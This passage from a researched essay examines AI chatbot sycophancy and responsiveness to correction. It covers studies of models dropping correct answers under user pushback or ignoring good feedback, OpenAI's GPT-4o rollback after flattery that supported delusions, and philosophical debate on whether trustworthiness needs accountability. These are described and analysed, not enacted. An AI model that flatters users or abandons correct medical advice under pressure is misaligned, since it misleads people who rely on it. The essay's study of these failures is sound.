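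Gemma 3 12B, the model studied most closely, changed 13 percent of its answers when it could see them and 33 percent when it couldn't. Seeing its earlier answer made the model more confident, even though having already given an answer is no evidence that it is right. Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. When its answer was hidden and the advice contradicted it, its confidence fell about 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. It gave roughly the right weight to advice that agreed with it.

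An error of this size can easily change an answer. Suppose a model is 80 percent sure, and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to 0.8 × 0.3/(0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63 percent, so it should keep its answer. If its confidence fell 2.6 times as far, to about 36 percent, it would switch. Gemma even switched when the adviser's stated accuracy was 50 percent, which is no better than chance on a two-option question. When its original answer was hidden, it switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77 percent.

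*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for the opposite fault by giving models excellent feedback. Whenever a model got a problem wrong, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and sometimes a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The model could then try again up to ten times. All the models, including Llama 4 and Claude 3.7, levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the good feedback. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, even the best remained 15 to 25 percentage points below that level. Another model classified the errors that the two versions of Claude 3.7 never fixed and, depending on the test, attributed 63 to 100 percent of them to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback.

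The researchers call this "resistance", but it may be inability, since a student can accept all of a teacher's feedback and still be unable to solve the problem. The multiple-choice tests are better evidence of resistance, because models often kept choosing the same one or two options after the feedback had ruled them out. Overconfidence did not seem to explain this, since models that were more confident at the start were no less likely to improve.

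User feedback still helps models correct their responses, evidently because users notice faults that models don't detect. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared models' attempts to improve a response with and without a comment from the user. With the comment, models fixed the problem in 9 to 35 percent more cases. In the more natural of the paper's two sets of examples, a large model fixed 89 percent of problems with the comment and 70 percent without it.

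Jiang and colleagues gave feedback only on wrong answers, so their experiment would not have penalized a model that accepted every objection. In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, a model that rejected every objection would have ranked first. A test of responsiveness has to include both good and bad objections, or it will reward one of these faults.

### Current models

In 2026, researchers began to measure both. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* uses two rates that correspond to r and w in the formula above: how often a model drops a right answer when the user pushes back without new information, and how often it corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. As the title indicates, efforts to reduce the first rate can also reduce the second. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* similarly concludes that a model becomes less responsive to context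 in general if developers reduce sycophancy without deciding how much the model should defer to users.

This can cancel out the benefit. Suppose the developer of the chatbot in the table trains it to revise only 5 percent of its right answers instead of 20 percent, but the share of wrong answers it revises also falls, from 90 percent to 20 percent. It ends with 80 right answers, the same number as if it had never revised any. An answer it stands by is right only 83 percent of the time, so the user learns little from the chatbot standing by it.

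Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) traced the problem through training in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, using 13 saved versions of openly available models from five families. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training sometimes did. Further training includes imitating sample answers as well as learning from people's preferences, so this doesn't show that learning from preferences is the sole cause.

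When the objection named a different answer, most of these further-trained models gave up answers they were confident in as often as answers they were unsure of. This is a bad sign, because a model can correct its wrong answers and keep its right ones only if it has some way to tell them apart, and confidence is the obvious candidate. Gemma was an exception, becoming less likely to change its answer as its confidence rose.

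Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight widely used models in longer conversations, in which another model played a user and sent five messages. In one example, a manager believes that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. If she says only that she needs the model to take her side, the model should keep saying that the colleague's intent is unproven. If she shows it a verified message in which the colleague admits it, the model should change its view. Refusing to agree with her then would also count as a failure.

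Under sustained pressure, the models tended to give in. When the researchers told the models to put accuracy first, the models became cold and dismissive instead. The researchers chose difficult scenarios and used a language model as the judge, so the test is better evidence of how models fail than of how often they fail in ordinary use. The test also separates expressing sympathy from agreeing with what a person says. For example, a chatbot can tell the woman with the two medicines that it understands she is in pain without telling her that the tablets are safe.

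How agreeable a model is offers a poor guide to how well it responds to correction. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared ten recent models on how much they validated users who described conflicts at home or at work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, while Grok 4.20 Reasoning, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus had moderate to high scores. We can't tell from these scores which model would hold firm about a drug interaction.

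One possible remedy is a second opinion that the user's objection cannot influence. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes Self-Blinding, a method in which a fresh copy of the model evaluates a decision before seeing anything that might bias it. This could stop a model from changing its answer merely because the user objected. But it would not correct a false claim about a drug that the model learned in training, because the fresh copy would have learned the same claim.

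### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, too agreeable. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was flattering them excessively and even supporting delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

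Changing the chatbot's instructions was a repair, and withdrawing the update was an intervention. Users could do neither by arguing with it. A user who persuaded it to stop flattering her would have improved only her own conversation.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later described this decision as "the wrong call", and promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could block future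 releases, even if the test results were good.

A thumbs-down is a small correction, and OpenAI says it usually means something has gone wrong. But people may also reward an answer for agreeing with them. So user feedback probably helped cause the fault that user complaints later helped expose. A provider can respond quickly to user feedback and still make its model less accurate, if that feedback mostly reflects what users enjoy.

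### How facts reach an answer

Reynolds makes this point more generally. He says a sycophantic system "accurately tracks the wrong target" because it responds well to signs of approval, while the user wants it to respond to the facts. He therefore asks how a fact could change what the system produces.

He calls an output *answerable* to the facts if a mismatch between the two can affect whether the system produces, accepts or withdraws that output. Being answerable in this sense does not require owing anyone reasons, so even a thermometer can be answerable to the temperature. A chatbot inherits some of its answerability from pharmacists and researchers, who corrected many mistakes before their writing became training text. But if researchers discover a dangerous drug interaction after training ends, the discovery cannot affect the model's answers unless it reaches the model some other way.

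A system has *corrective control* if it can detect and repair new errors like this. Reynolds includes in the system any databases, tools and human reviewers that are connected to the model for the task. He lists five conditions, which the woman's leaflet can illustrate:

- *Target access*: information about the facts must reach the system. She types in the warning from the leaflet.
- *Detectability*: the system must be able to register the mismatch. The chatbot must recognise that the warning contradicts its answer.
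- *Independence*: the check must not simply repeat the original error. The manufacturer wrote the leaflet without the chatbot's help.
- *Attribution*: the mismatch must be specific enough to guide a response. The leaflet names the other medicine.
- *Effective uptake*: the system must be able to improve its answer in time. The chatbot must change its advice before she takes the tablets.

If she asks only "Are you sure?", she gives the chatbot no new information about the medicines, though it may still find a mistake when it rechecks its answer. Asking a fresh copy of the model is little better, since it is likely to share the original's errors. Checking the answer against a database that pharmacists keep up to date, as in the earlier comparison of two chatbots, would help more.

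The framework explains why some objections deserve a response and others don't, but its practical value is unproven. Reynolds proposes experiments, such as testing whether access to records improves answers about medical guidelines more than answers that need a new measurement from the patient. He hasn't yet run them on real systems. He also acknowledges that a simpler theory based only on how much relevant information a system has could make some of the same predictions.

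Reynolds writes about how systems get things right, and he doesn't claim that corrective control is part of trustworthiness. He keeps it separate from reliability, since a system can be right very often without being able to repair a new error. To decide whether trustworthiness requires corrective control, we need to consider a reliable system that lacks it.

### A source that never errs

If a source were always right about medicines and nobody could correct it, then by the earlier formula, making it open to persuasion could only do harm. If it changed its answer after 20 percent of objections, one in five challenged answers would become wrong. For the woman with the two medicines, such an uncorrectable source would be better than any pharmacist, and it is hard to see what she would gain if someone could change its answers.

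A defender of correction might reply that trustworthiness depends on what a source *would* do if it were wrong. If two pharmacists had perfect records but one dismissed every objection, most people would trust that one less, and with good reason. Reynolds also holds that corrective control is a capacity, which a nearly flawless system may have but rarely use.

However, a pharmacist with a perfect record could still make a mistake tomorrow. We mind that she dismisses objections because nobody would be able to stop her. If she could not make mistakes, her refusal to listen might make her unpleasant, but her advice would be just as safe to follow.

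A printed multiplication table can stay correct forever without changing, but a list of drug interactions can't, because companies introduce new drugs and researchers discover new dangers. Even an infallible source on medicines would have to keep taking in new facts, though it would never have to retract an answer. Trustworthiness in a changing field therefore requires sensitivity to the facts, but it doesn't require that anyone be able to correct the source.

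The user would still have a problem, because she would struggle to tell an infallible source that rejects every objection from a stubborn one that is often wrong. A source that responds to correction gives her evidence that an uncorrectable source cannot. In the table, a chatbot's decision to stand by an answer was informative only because it would probably have changed a wrong one. But this evidence affects whether her trust is justified, and a source can be trustworthy before anyone has good evidence that it is.

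Even a source with perfect knowledge of medicines should accept correction about what a user prefers. A user might say that she would rather put up with pain than take tablets that make her drowsy at work. If the source keeps urging her to take them, it ignores a decision that belongs to her, even if it is right about the drugs. Pulipaka and colleagues include a rule that advice should leave personal decisions with the user. A source could therefore be trustworthy about the facts but not as an adviser.

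For facts, correction matters because sources make mistakes. Every current chatbot makes them, so anyone choosing one should care a great deal about how it responds when it is wrong. But an infallible source would be trustworthy even if it could not be corrected, so correctability is not necessary for trustworthiness. Responsiveness to correction is one of the things that can make a fallible source trustworthy.

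### Who is entitled to correct

If responsiveness to correction only means sensitivity to error, it doesn't require anyone to have a right to correct the system. When a model writes a program, runs it and fixes it after an error message, nobody has called it to account. The woman's leaflet gives her no authority over the chatbot either, and her objection is good if the leaflet is right, whoever she is. A pharmacist's objection should usually count for more than a stranger's, but only because the pharmacist is more likely to be right.

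Repair and intervention, however, do require authority. Suppose a stranger broke into the provider's computers and corrected the chatbot's wrong answer about a drug. The chatbot would be more accurate, but users shouldn't rely on it, because the next intruder might introduce an error. A trustworthy system should therefore let authorized people change it and prevent anyone else from doing so.

Authority over a system is control, which Bovens distinguishes from accountability. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update in public, and its reputation was at stake, but a company that can choose whether to explain itself lacks the obligation that Bovens's definition of accountability requires. The rollback would have removed the faulty update even if OpenAI had said nothing about it.

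Some writers use "accountability" more broadly. *Epistemic accountability*, Michael Rowe's note on AI in education, counts openness to challenge as one of three mechanisms of accountability, along with traceable evidence and consequences for reputation. Rowe's example is a teacher who must defend or retract a claim when a student questions it. He thinks language models tend instead to agree with students who are wrong. In this broader sense, a source that responds well to objections is already accountable to some extent.

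But Rowe's teacher both responds to the student's evidence and owes the student a defence of what she said. A chatbot could respond perfectly to evidence without owing anyone a defence. Whether a source must also owe people a defence of what it tells them depends on what it is to assert something, and the value of correction doesn't determine that.

Accountability matters for repair in a more practical way, because the provider has to stay motivated to do it. Fixing errors about rare drug combinations costs money, and few customers would notice if the provider stopped. If nobody could question the provider, users would be relying on its professional pride to keep the repairs going.

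## The case that a source must be accountable for what it says

If a pharmacist tells the woman that her two medicines are safe together, she can ask him how he knows, and if he is wrong she can complain to him. Some philosophers think that this is part of what it is to tell someone something, and not just a safeguard against bad advice. Their work suggests an argument for including accountability in the definition of a trustworthy source:

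1. To trust a source for the truth is to believe it on its word.
2. To give one's word is to take on a commitment to defend the claim when someone challenges it, or else withdraw it.
3. Only something that others can sanction for breaking this commitment can take it on.
4. Nobody can sanction a language model in this way.
5. So language models are not trustworthy sources in this sense.

The argument combines the views of several people, some of whom would reject parts of it. If it works, a source must be accountable to be trustworthy, but accountability isn't enough. A pharmacist who lies about medicines is accountable for what he says, but he isn't trustworthy. By this argument, a chatbot would not be a trustworthy source however accurate it was, because it never gives anyone its word.

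### Taking someone's word

The first premise comes from *assurance* views of testimony, defended by the philosophers Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman. Suppose you see your neighbour leave the house with an umbrella and conclude that it will rain. If it stays dry, you can't complain to her, because she didn't tell you anything. If she had told you it would rain, she would have had to answer for being wrong. On Moran's view, a speaker who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth, which gives you a different kind of reason to believe it than watching her does. Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust.

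Richard Holton's account explains why believing someone in this way counts as trust. He thinks trusting people means relying on them while being ready to feel betrayed if they let us down. We take this attitude towards those we hold responsible for what they do. A driver may be furious when her car breaks down, but she doesn't normally think it owes her an apology. A user might feel betrayed by a chatbot, but that wouldn't make the chatbot responsible. If trustworthiness is whatever makes trust fitting, as Jones holds, then on Holton's account only something we can sensibly hold responsible can be trustworthy.

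People can still learn from things that don't give their word. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, uses Edward Craig's distinction between *informants*, who tell us things, and *indicators*, which we learn from by observing them. Almotahari suggests that language models might be indicators, like reliable clocks. If so, the woman could learn from a chatbot that her medicines are safe to take together, but she wouldn't be taking its word for it.

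It isn't obvious that she would lose anything important. A shop's guarantee gives the buyer a claim against the shop if a watch runs slow, but it doesn't make the watch keep better time. Similarly, a pharmacist's willingness to answer for his advice doesn't make the advice true. It may suggest that he is careful, but then it is evidence of his reliability, and Durán could accept that without putting accountability in the definition. A defender of the assurance view can reply that the woman has a right to the truth from the pharmacist that she could not have from a clock. That difference is real, but it supports only a limited version of the first premise, because it shows what is special about believing a person without showing that this is the only way to trust a source for the truth.

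### A commitment to defend or withdraw

The second premise comes from the American philosopher Robert Brandom. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) applies his work to AI. Brandom holds that asserting something is an action, and that whoever does it takes responsibility for justifying the claim to others and for accepting what follows from it. Someone who says that a thing is made entirely of copper ought to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is made of aluminium. Some of the consequences are practical, so a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but shows no sign of trying to get out doesn't really mean it.

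Brandom contrasts a person who says something is red with a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. If the parrot is reliable, we can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as we could from a light sensor. But the parrot has not made a claim that it could defend or that we could hold it to. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like the squawks. They say these outputs provide no reason for belief until someone takes responsibility for them.

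A source doesn't have to be accountable to give us a reason to believe something. If we can infer from a reliable squawk that something red is nearby, then the squawk is a reason to believe it. Whoever draws that inference is responsible for drawing it well, but so is someone who infers from smoke that there is a fire.

Chatbots also do much more than parrots. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, point out that we expect people who assert something to defend it against reasonable challenges, explain their reasons, avoid contradicting it a moment later, and retract it if it proves unsupported. Advanced chatbots do all of this fairly well. Sparrow and Flenady respond that ChatGPT can report that red things are coloured but can't stop at a red light. That example is less convincing now that developers connect language models to tools that let them act. But Sparrow and Flenady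 also argue that nobody could hold ChatGPT responsible for failing to stop, and this argument doesn't depend on what ChatGPT can do.

The disagreement is partly about what "commitment" means. As the philosopher Marsili notes, accounts of being committed to the truth of a claim are often vague. It might mean being *disposed* to defend the claim or withdraw it, which a chatbot can be, or being *bound* to do so. Suppose the chatbot tells the woman on Monday that the combination is safe, and on Tuesday, in a new conversation without memory, that it is dangerous. A pharmacist who did this would owe her an explanation. The chatbot might produce one if she pasted in Monday's answer, but nothing binds it to what it said before. The argument depends on this stronger sense of commitment, because a disposition to defend or withdraw claims is just responsiveness to correction.

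### Butlin and Viebahn's two conditions

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an entity can make assertions only if it meets two conditions. Its outputs must have a *descriptive function*, which means roughly that they are supposed to represent the world correctly. The agents it interacts with must also be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms.

A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first condition, because its outputs are supposed to be probable continuations, whether or not they are true. Developers can give a model a descriptive function by training it further for correctness, or for "groundedness", which means basing its claims on sources. Butlin and Viebahn think such models may meet the first condition, but not the second.

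As Williams and Bayne explain, Butlin and Viebahn think a speaker is open to sanction only if listeners keep track of her credibility, she is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for her. Users can keep track of how often a chatbot is right. Some chatbots may also be sensitive to this, since developers use people's ratings to train them. But Butlin and Viebahn argue that losing credibility isn't bad for a chatbot, because it has no interests. They suggest that it would probably have to be conscious or care about something to have interests.

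In one thought experiment, a thermometer has a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its accuracy and it responds to their complaints, but it would be odd to say that they are punishing it or that its readings are assertions.

### Penalties in training

Developers can deduct points for false answers when they train a model, which usually leads the model to give fewer of them. Butlin and Viebahn deny that this is a sanction, though it resembles one. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* quotes their argument that people can take away a system's credibility points and give it negative feedback, but that none of this is bad for the system. On their view, a penalty in training is like recalibrating a thermometer.

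Someone who thinks a model can care about its goals will not accept this. But even if penalties were bad for models, they might be the wrong kind of sanction, partly because they come from the wrong party. Butlin and Viebahn require that the agents a speaker interacts with be able to sanction it, whereas the developer imposes most penalties before the woman asks her question, and for answers to other questions. In Bovens's terms, this is control rather than accountability. If she gives the answer a thumbs-down, she comes closer to sanctioning the chatbot herself, but the provider decides whether her rating has any effect.

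The other reason is that the penalty may not fall on whatever gave the answer. A pharmacist who loses his licence for bad advice is the same person who gave it, and he can remember doing so. If the provider retrains the model, the altered model usually has no record of the conversation. Whether people call it the same model or a successor, it is hard to see the retraining as a penalty that the woman has imposed on the speaker who misled her.

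If the purpose of sanctions is to make speakers careful, training penalties may serve it better than professional tribunals do, since a developer can apply them millions of times before anyone relies on an answer. But then sanctions are only a cause of reliability. Anyone who argues that accountability is part of trustworthiness must therefore claim that sanctions matter because they give the listener standing to hold the speaker to his word, which training penalties don't do.

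### Responsibility without sanctions

If the listener's standing is what matters, it's less clear why losing credibility has to be bad for the speaker. A man who breaks a promise to a friend wrongs her even if he doesn't care what she thinks and loses nothing by it. The third premise would be more plausible if it required only that a speaker be able to be responsible to the listener.

Sparrow and Flenady start from the widespread view that machines can't be morally responsible for what they do, and infer that machines can't assert anything. They hold that view because they think we can't hold something responsible unless it could conceivably feel remorse, and that we could never tell whether a thing that looked like a filing cabinet was feeling remorse. They admit that this reason is controversial, but say that any other reason for denying machines moral responsibility would do just as well.

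That inference overlooks the fact that responsibility comes in degrees. A six-year-old isn't fully responsible for her actions, but she can tell her parents that she has fed the cat, and they can reasonably be annoyed if she hasn't. So a machine that isn't a full moral agent might still be responsible enough to make an assertion. Sparrow and Flenady would have to show that machines lack even as much responsibility as a child has. They try to do so in their remarks about remorse, so their argument depends more on that controversial reason than they suggest.

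Almotahari argues, without appealing to sanctions, that language models can't make assertions. When people pass on knowledge by giving their word, they cooperate with their listeners, and this requires *discursive respect*. A speaker has this respect if she is disposed to give proper weight to what her listener wants from the conversation, and to act accordingly. People who benefit from such respect ought to return it, or they are free riders. Almotahari concludes that language models can't be showing us this respect, since we don't owe it to them.

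Someone could reverse this argument and say that if a chatbot did give proper weight to the woman's need for a correct answer, perhaps we would owe it something. But the account is useful here because it separates two claims that the original argument joins. Almotahari's discursive respect is similar to what Jones thinks trustworthy people have, and a speaker could have it without being open to any sanction. If giving one's word requires this respect and not exposure to sanctions, today's chatbots may still be unable to give their word, but not because they lack accountability.

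### Proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne reject the assumption that a speaker either can assert things or can't. A toddler who is asked what she did today might answer "zoo!" She may only partly understand the word, she doesn't worry about her reputation, and losing credibility isn't bad for her in any robust sense. But she is doing something close to what her older brother does when he says they went to the zoo. Williams and Bayne call this *proto-assertion*, where the speaker has only some of the features of someone who makes assertions, or has them only to a limited degree.

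Williams and Bayne think current chatbots are proto-asserters too, though with a different mix of features. For example, chatbots may have something like beliefs. They cite experiments by Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns of activity inside two language models that tracked whether statements were true. When the researchers altered these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. Williams and Bayne also note that users can judge chatbots by the norms of assertion, and that some chatbots respond appropriately to correction. The thermometer with the button is a much weaker candidate, because it can't explain or defend its readings.

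The comparison with a toddler describes chatbots more convincingly than the comparison with a parrot. It also weakens any argument that chatbots lack some ability entirely. But it doesn't show that chatbots can be held accountable for what they say. The toddler resembles an adult speaker in several ways, yet nobody would hold her to her word about medicines. If the woman relied on the toddler's answer, she would be relying on a parent to correct it. A chatbot may understand far more about drugs than the toddler and still be no more accountable for what it tells the woman.

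### Testimony without a testifier

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, thinks the problem lies in theories of testimony. He says standard accounts assume that a testifier must intend to testify, must be open to others' judgment as a rational and responsible agent, and must be something one can trust. These assumptions rule out machines from the start, although people clearly get beliefs from machines, as Freiman does when his car's navigation system announces that a road is closed.

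He therefore proposes a separate concept, *AI-testimony*. A person gains knowledge through AI-testimony if a conversational AI's output states or implies something true, no other human is directly involved in generating and delivering that output, and she experiences it much as she would a human's testimony.

Freiman is right that the standard theories leave out something common. He also gives a good example against the requirement of intention. Readers learn things from Sylvia Plath's diaries, which were published after her death, although she had no direct intention of telling them anything. But the example also supports the assurance view. A reader misled by an entry can't complain that Plath broke her word, because she never gave it to the reader.

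Meeting the condition about experience doesn't make a chatbot more trustworthy either. A chatbot that sounds more like a pharmacist isn't more likely to be right, or more accountable if it is wrong. Freiman agrees that a chatbot can't be responsible for what it says, and thinks we should assess the people and institutions behind it. So his concept describes how people can learn from a chatbot, but it doesn't mean that anyone has vouched for what the chatbot tells them.

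### Publishing a model's words

TsviBT (2025) argues in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that nobody should share text from a large language model (LLM) as though a person had written it, because readers want to question the thinking behind a claim and see how it develops. They also keep track of who has been right before, so they want an author to stake some reputation on the claim. Someone who posts a model's text and, once it turns out to be wrong, says it wasn't meant seriously is cheating them.

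TsviBT also wants readers to be able to trace a claim to its source. Suppose Carol calls Alice a liar and Bob calls Alice a cheat. David may think he has two witnesses against Alice, when both are repeating what Eve told them.

Some people who commented on the post thought it claimed too much. One compared two imaginary posts, the first giving a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, an unproven claim about whole numbers, and the second collecting Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses. If a model had written both, the commenter argued, the first would keep its value because anyone could check the number, but the second would be worthless. The woman's question about whether her medicines are safe together falls between these cases. The answer doesn't depend on who gives it, but she can't check it as easily as the number could be checked.

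Other commenters objected to the claim that there is no thinking behind a model's text, pointing out that models investigate and correct themselves on difficult tasks. TsviBT replied that models still lack the deeper processes by which people form new concepts. The norm about publishing doesn't depend on this dispute. Another commenter observed that nearly the same norm would apply to someone who hired a human ghostwriter, and TsviBT agrees that a model's text wouldn't be *your* testimony even if the model had a mind. This argument is the most persuasive part of the post because it depends on who answers for the words, not on what goes on inside the model.

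### The provider as speaker

Perhaps a provider has to answer for its chatbot's words, just as a politician who reads out a ghostwriter's speech has to answer for it. The philosopher Philip Nickel compares artificial speech to that of an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She does the talking, but he is responsible for what she says on his behalf. If chatbots are *proxies* like this, the fourth premise is true but matters little. Although nobody can sanction the chatbot, people can sanction the company that speaks through it, and the company can be a trustworthy source.

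Williams and Bayne raise two problems for this reply. First, the daughter clearly speaks for her father, but nobody at the provider decided to tell the woman that her medicines were safe together. Second, neither of the two kinds of proxy fits a chatbot well. Someone who reads from a script only passes on another person's assertion, and an advanced chatbot seems to do more than that. Someone who chooses their own words, like a spokesperson, makes assertions about what the other person thinks. A chatbot in that role would need the abilities that the proxy reply was meant to make unnecessary.

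Löhr argues that the reply also misplaces responsibility. Speech creates responsibilities to particular people. Someone who tells a friend that a bank opens on Sundays owes that friend, not the public, a true and well-founded answer. Löhr imagines a future version of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that takes about a year to learn its owner's habits. If the owner orders chocolate through Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes her an apology. But if Alexa tells her that the sun is shining when it isn't, or fails to turn on the oven at six as she asked, Löhr thinks she can't reasonably blame Amazon. The company sold her a device that has to make mistakes in order to learn, and it can't predict or control each thing the device says.

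Löhr calls this a *speech act responsibility gap*. The user expects someone to answer to her for a false statement, but neither the machine nor the company is suited to do so. He thinks we have two options, and he prefers the first, which is to extend our concept of responsibility to some chatbots. The other is to conclude that they don't really speak, in which case we have no words for what they do.

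The second option is less mysterious than he suggests. We already say that a navigation system "says" to turn left, without wondering whether it has made a commitment. His case against the company also depends on the imaginary Alexa. A user can teach an assistant when she likes dinner, but she doesn't teach a chatbot pharmacology, so the provider can't excuse an error there by saying that it needed more time to get to know her.

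A company also doesn't need to predict or control every statement to answer for it. A newspaper's owner can agree to stand behind articles he hasn't read, and a pharmacy chain could promise its customers to stand behind every answer in its app. Whether companies have to do so without such a promise is partly a legal question, which courts have begun to consider. But Löhr is right that a company doesn't vouch for each thing a chatbot says just by making and selling it.

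Companies can also do something weaker, which Sparrow and Flenady call *vouching*. A manufacturer or regulator vouches for a machine by claiming that its outputs are a good reason to believe certain things. The person who vouches doesn't have to explain how the machine works. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has watched it perform reliably. But if others dispute the claim, that person can't defend it by replying that "the machine said so". Sparrow and Flenady warn that it may be unjust to hold people responsible for outputs they never agreed to vouch for and couldn't have checked.

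Vouching for a chatbot is different from asserting what it says. Suppose a provider vouches that its chatbot answers correctly for 99 percent of common drug combinations, and the chatbot gives the woman a wrong answer about one. The provider's claim may still be true, because it allowed for one mistake in a hundred. A pharmacist who had given her the same wrong answer would have to take it back, however good his record.

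This difference affects the earlier example of two chatbots that give identical answers, where courts and regulators can hold only one of the makers to account. If that maker stands behind every answer, its users can take its word about their medicines. On the accountability argument, the other maker's users can't, so accountability would be part of what makes the first maker a trustworthy source. But if the accountable maker vouches only for the chatbot's overall success rate, its users have nobody's word about their medicines.

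## The case that trustworthiness and accountability are separate

Perhaps the woman with the two medicines needs only a source that is honest and knows about drugs, and some way of telling that it is, rather than anyone's word. The philosopher Onora O'Neill separates these two needs. Her advice on restoring trust, quoted in the World Economic Forum's *6 ways tech can earn our trust* (2017), is first to be trustworthy and then to give other people good evidence of it. O'Neill thinks accountability can help with both steps, but on her view a source can be trustworthy without it.

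### Honesty, competence and reliability

In *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017), a briefing she wrote with the banker James Bardrick, O'Neill names three standards for judging trustworthiness: honesty in the claims and commitments people make, competence at the tasks in question, and reliability, which means being consistently honest and competent. She says these are indispensable but not the only standards that matter. Her earlier lecture, *Trust, Trustworthiness and Audit* (2009), adds motivation to the list, which affects how we judge people who do good work for bad reasons.

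We usually have to judge something narrow, such as whether a driver is telling the truth about an accident, and surveys of trust don't help us do that. In a 2007 poll that O'Neill cites, 90 percent of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18 percent said the same of journalists. But someone who trusts doctors in general may have good reason to distrust one who treated her badly. Other people's trust isn't good evidence of trustworthiness either, since investors trusted the fraudster Bernie Madoff with billions of dollars.

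O'Neill calls accountability *second-order*. A pharmacist's first-order task is to give sound advice, and an inspector then judges how well he does it. The inspector's report can give the pharmacist an incentive to advise well, because a bad report will have consequences for him, and it can give customers who know little about drugs some evidence about whether to trust him. It can do either without the other. Inspections might frighten every pharmacist into taking more care and still produce reports that no customer can understand.

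### When accountability does harm

Both jobs can also go so badly that people would be better off without the inspection. O'Neill's main example, in *Assessment, Public Accountability and Trust* (2005), is the ranking of British schools by exam results. The rankings add up grades as if an A were worth the same in every subject, and she sees little evidence that it is. Because pupils choose many of their subjects, they and their schools gain by moving towards easier ones. She says fewer pupils in state schools took exams in modern languages once the subject became optional.

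Schools also have a reason to concentrate on pupils near a grade boundary. Suppose a ranking counts how many of a school's 100 pupils get a C or better. Sixty will do so anyway, 15 will just miss it, and 25 are far below. If the teachers spend their spare hours on the 15, the school's score could rise from 60 to 75. If they help the 25 instead, those pupils might learn much more, but the score would stay at 60. If the ranking leads teachers to choose the 15, it makes the school worse at its real job of educating all its pupils.

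It would also have made the school harder to judge, because parents would see a score of 75 and think the teaching had improved. Even an accurate ranking shows only that one school did better than another on the chosen measure, and the top school in a weak area may still be poor. Rankings of chatbots can have the same two effects. The cautious chatbot that sent people with rare drug combinations to a pharmacist made fewer errors but scored lower on an ordinary test.

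Accountability can also hide people's trustworthiness. Doctors have to give patients long consent forms, which O'Neill thinks many patients can't understand. A signature protects the doctor from liability, but a short, honest explanation might do more to earn the patient's trust.

O'Neill's evidence that accountability has failed more widely is weaker. In 2009 she said that polls generally showed trust falling over the decades in which accountability had increased, and suggested that accountability was the wrong remedy. The two trends could have separate causes, and in 2017 she said that the polls had changed little in recent years. *Reforming accountability*, a document on English school inspections, cites international evidence that comparing schools directly can raise attainment, though it also includes the caveat that even good measures can create perverse incentives. If those studies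 measured attainment by exam results, they may share the fault O'Neill complains about, but they are still a reason not to assume that rankings always do harm.

She supports what she calls intelligent accountability, in which independent people who understand the work judge it and explain their findings clearly. Her claim that some systems of accountability are better than others depends on a difference between accountability and trustworthiness. If being open to inspection were what made schools trustworthy, we couldn't meaningfully ask whether an inspection makes them more trustworthy.

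### Four cases

Accountability may still be one of several necessary parts of trustworthiness. We can test this by looking for cases where either is present without the other.

Suppose a retired pharmacologist answers strangers' questions on an anonymous website. She knows her subject, says when she is unsure, and checks recent research before replying. The site keeps no records of who wrote what, so nobody can trace her, report her or damage her reputation. She meets O'Neill's three standards, and her advice would be no better if the site started recording names. She seems trustworthy without being accountable.

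The readers in this case cannot sanction the writer. Someone who accepts the argument from assertion might say that she can give her word only because people can sanction her. If that means these particular readers must be able to sanction her, then she tells them nothing when she writes that two medicines are dangerous together, which is hard to believe. If it means only that she must be the kind of speaker whom people can sanction in other settings, then she can give her word here without being accountable to anyone for it.

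A surgeon can be accountable for his work without being trustworthy. He might be careless but, after each botched operation, explain himself to a tribunal, apologise and pay full damages.

The surgeon's case also shows why people confuse trustworthiness with accountability. Suppose a botched operation would be 99 times as bad for a patient as a successful one would be good. By the earlier formula, she needs a surgeon who succeeds more than 99 percent of the time. If the promise of damages makes a botched operation only nine times as bad, she needs one who succeeds more than 90 percent of the time. A surgeon who succeeds 95 percent of the time is then worth the risk, even though he operates no more carefully than before. His accountability has made relying on him sensible by reducing her possible loss, although damages can compensate for few injuries this fully.

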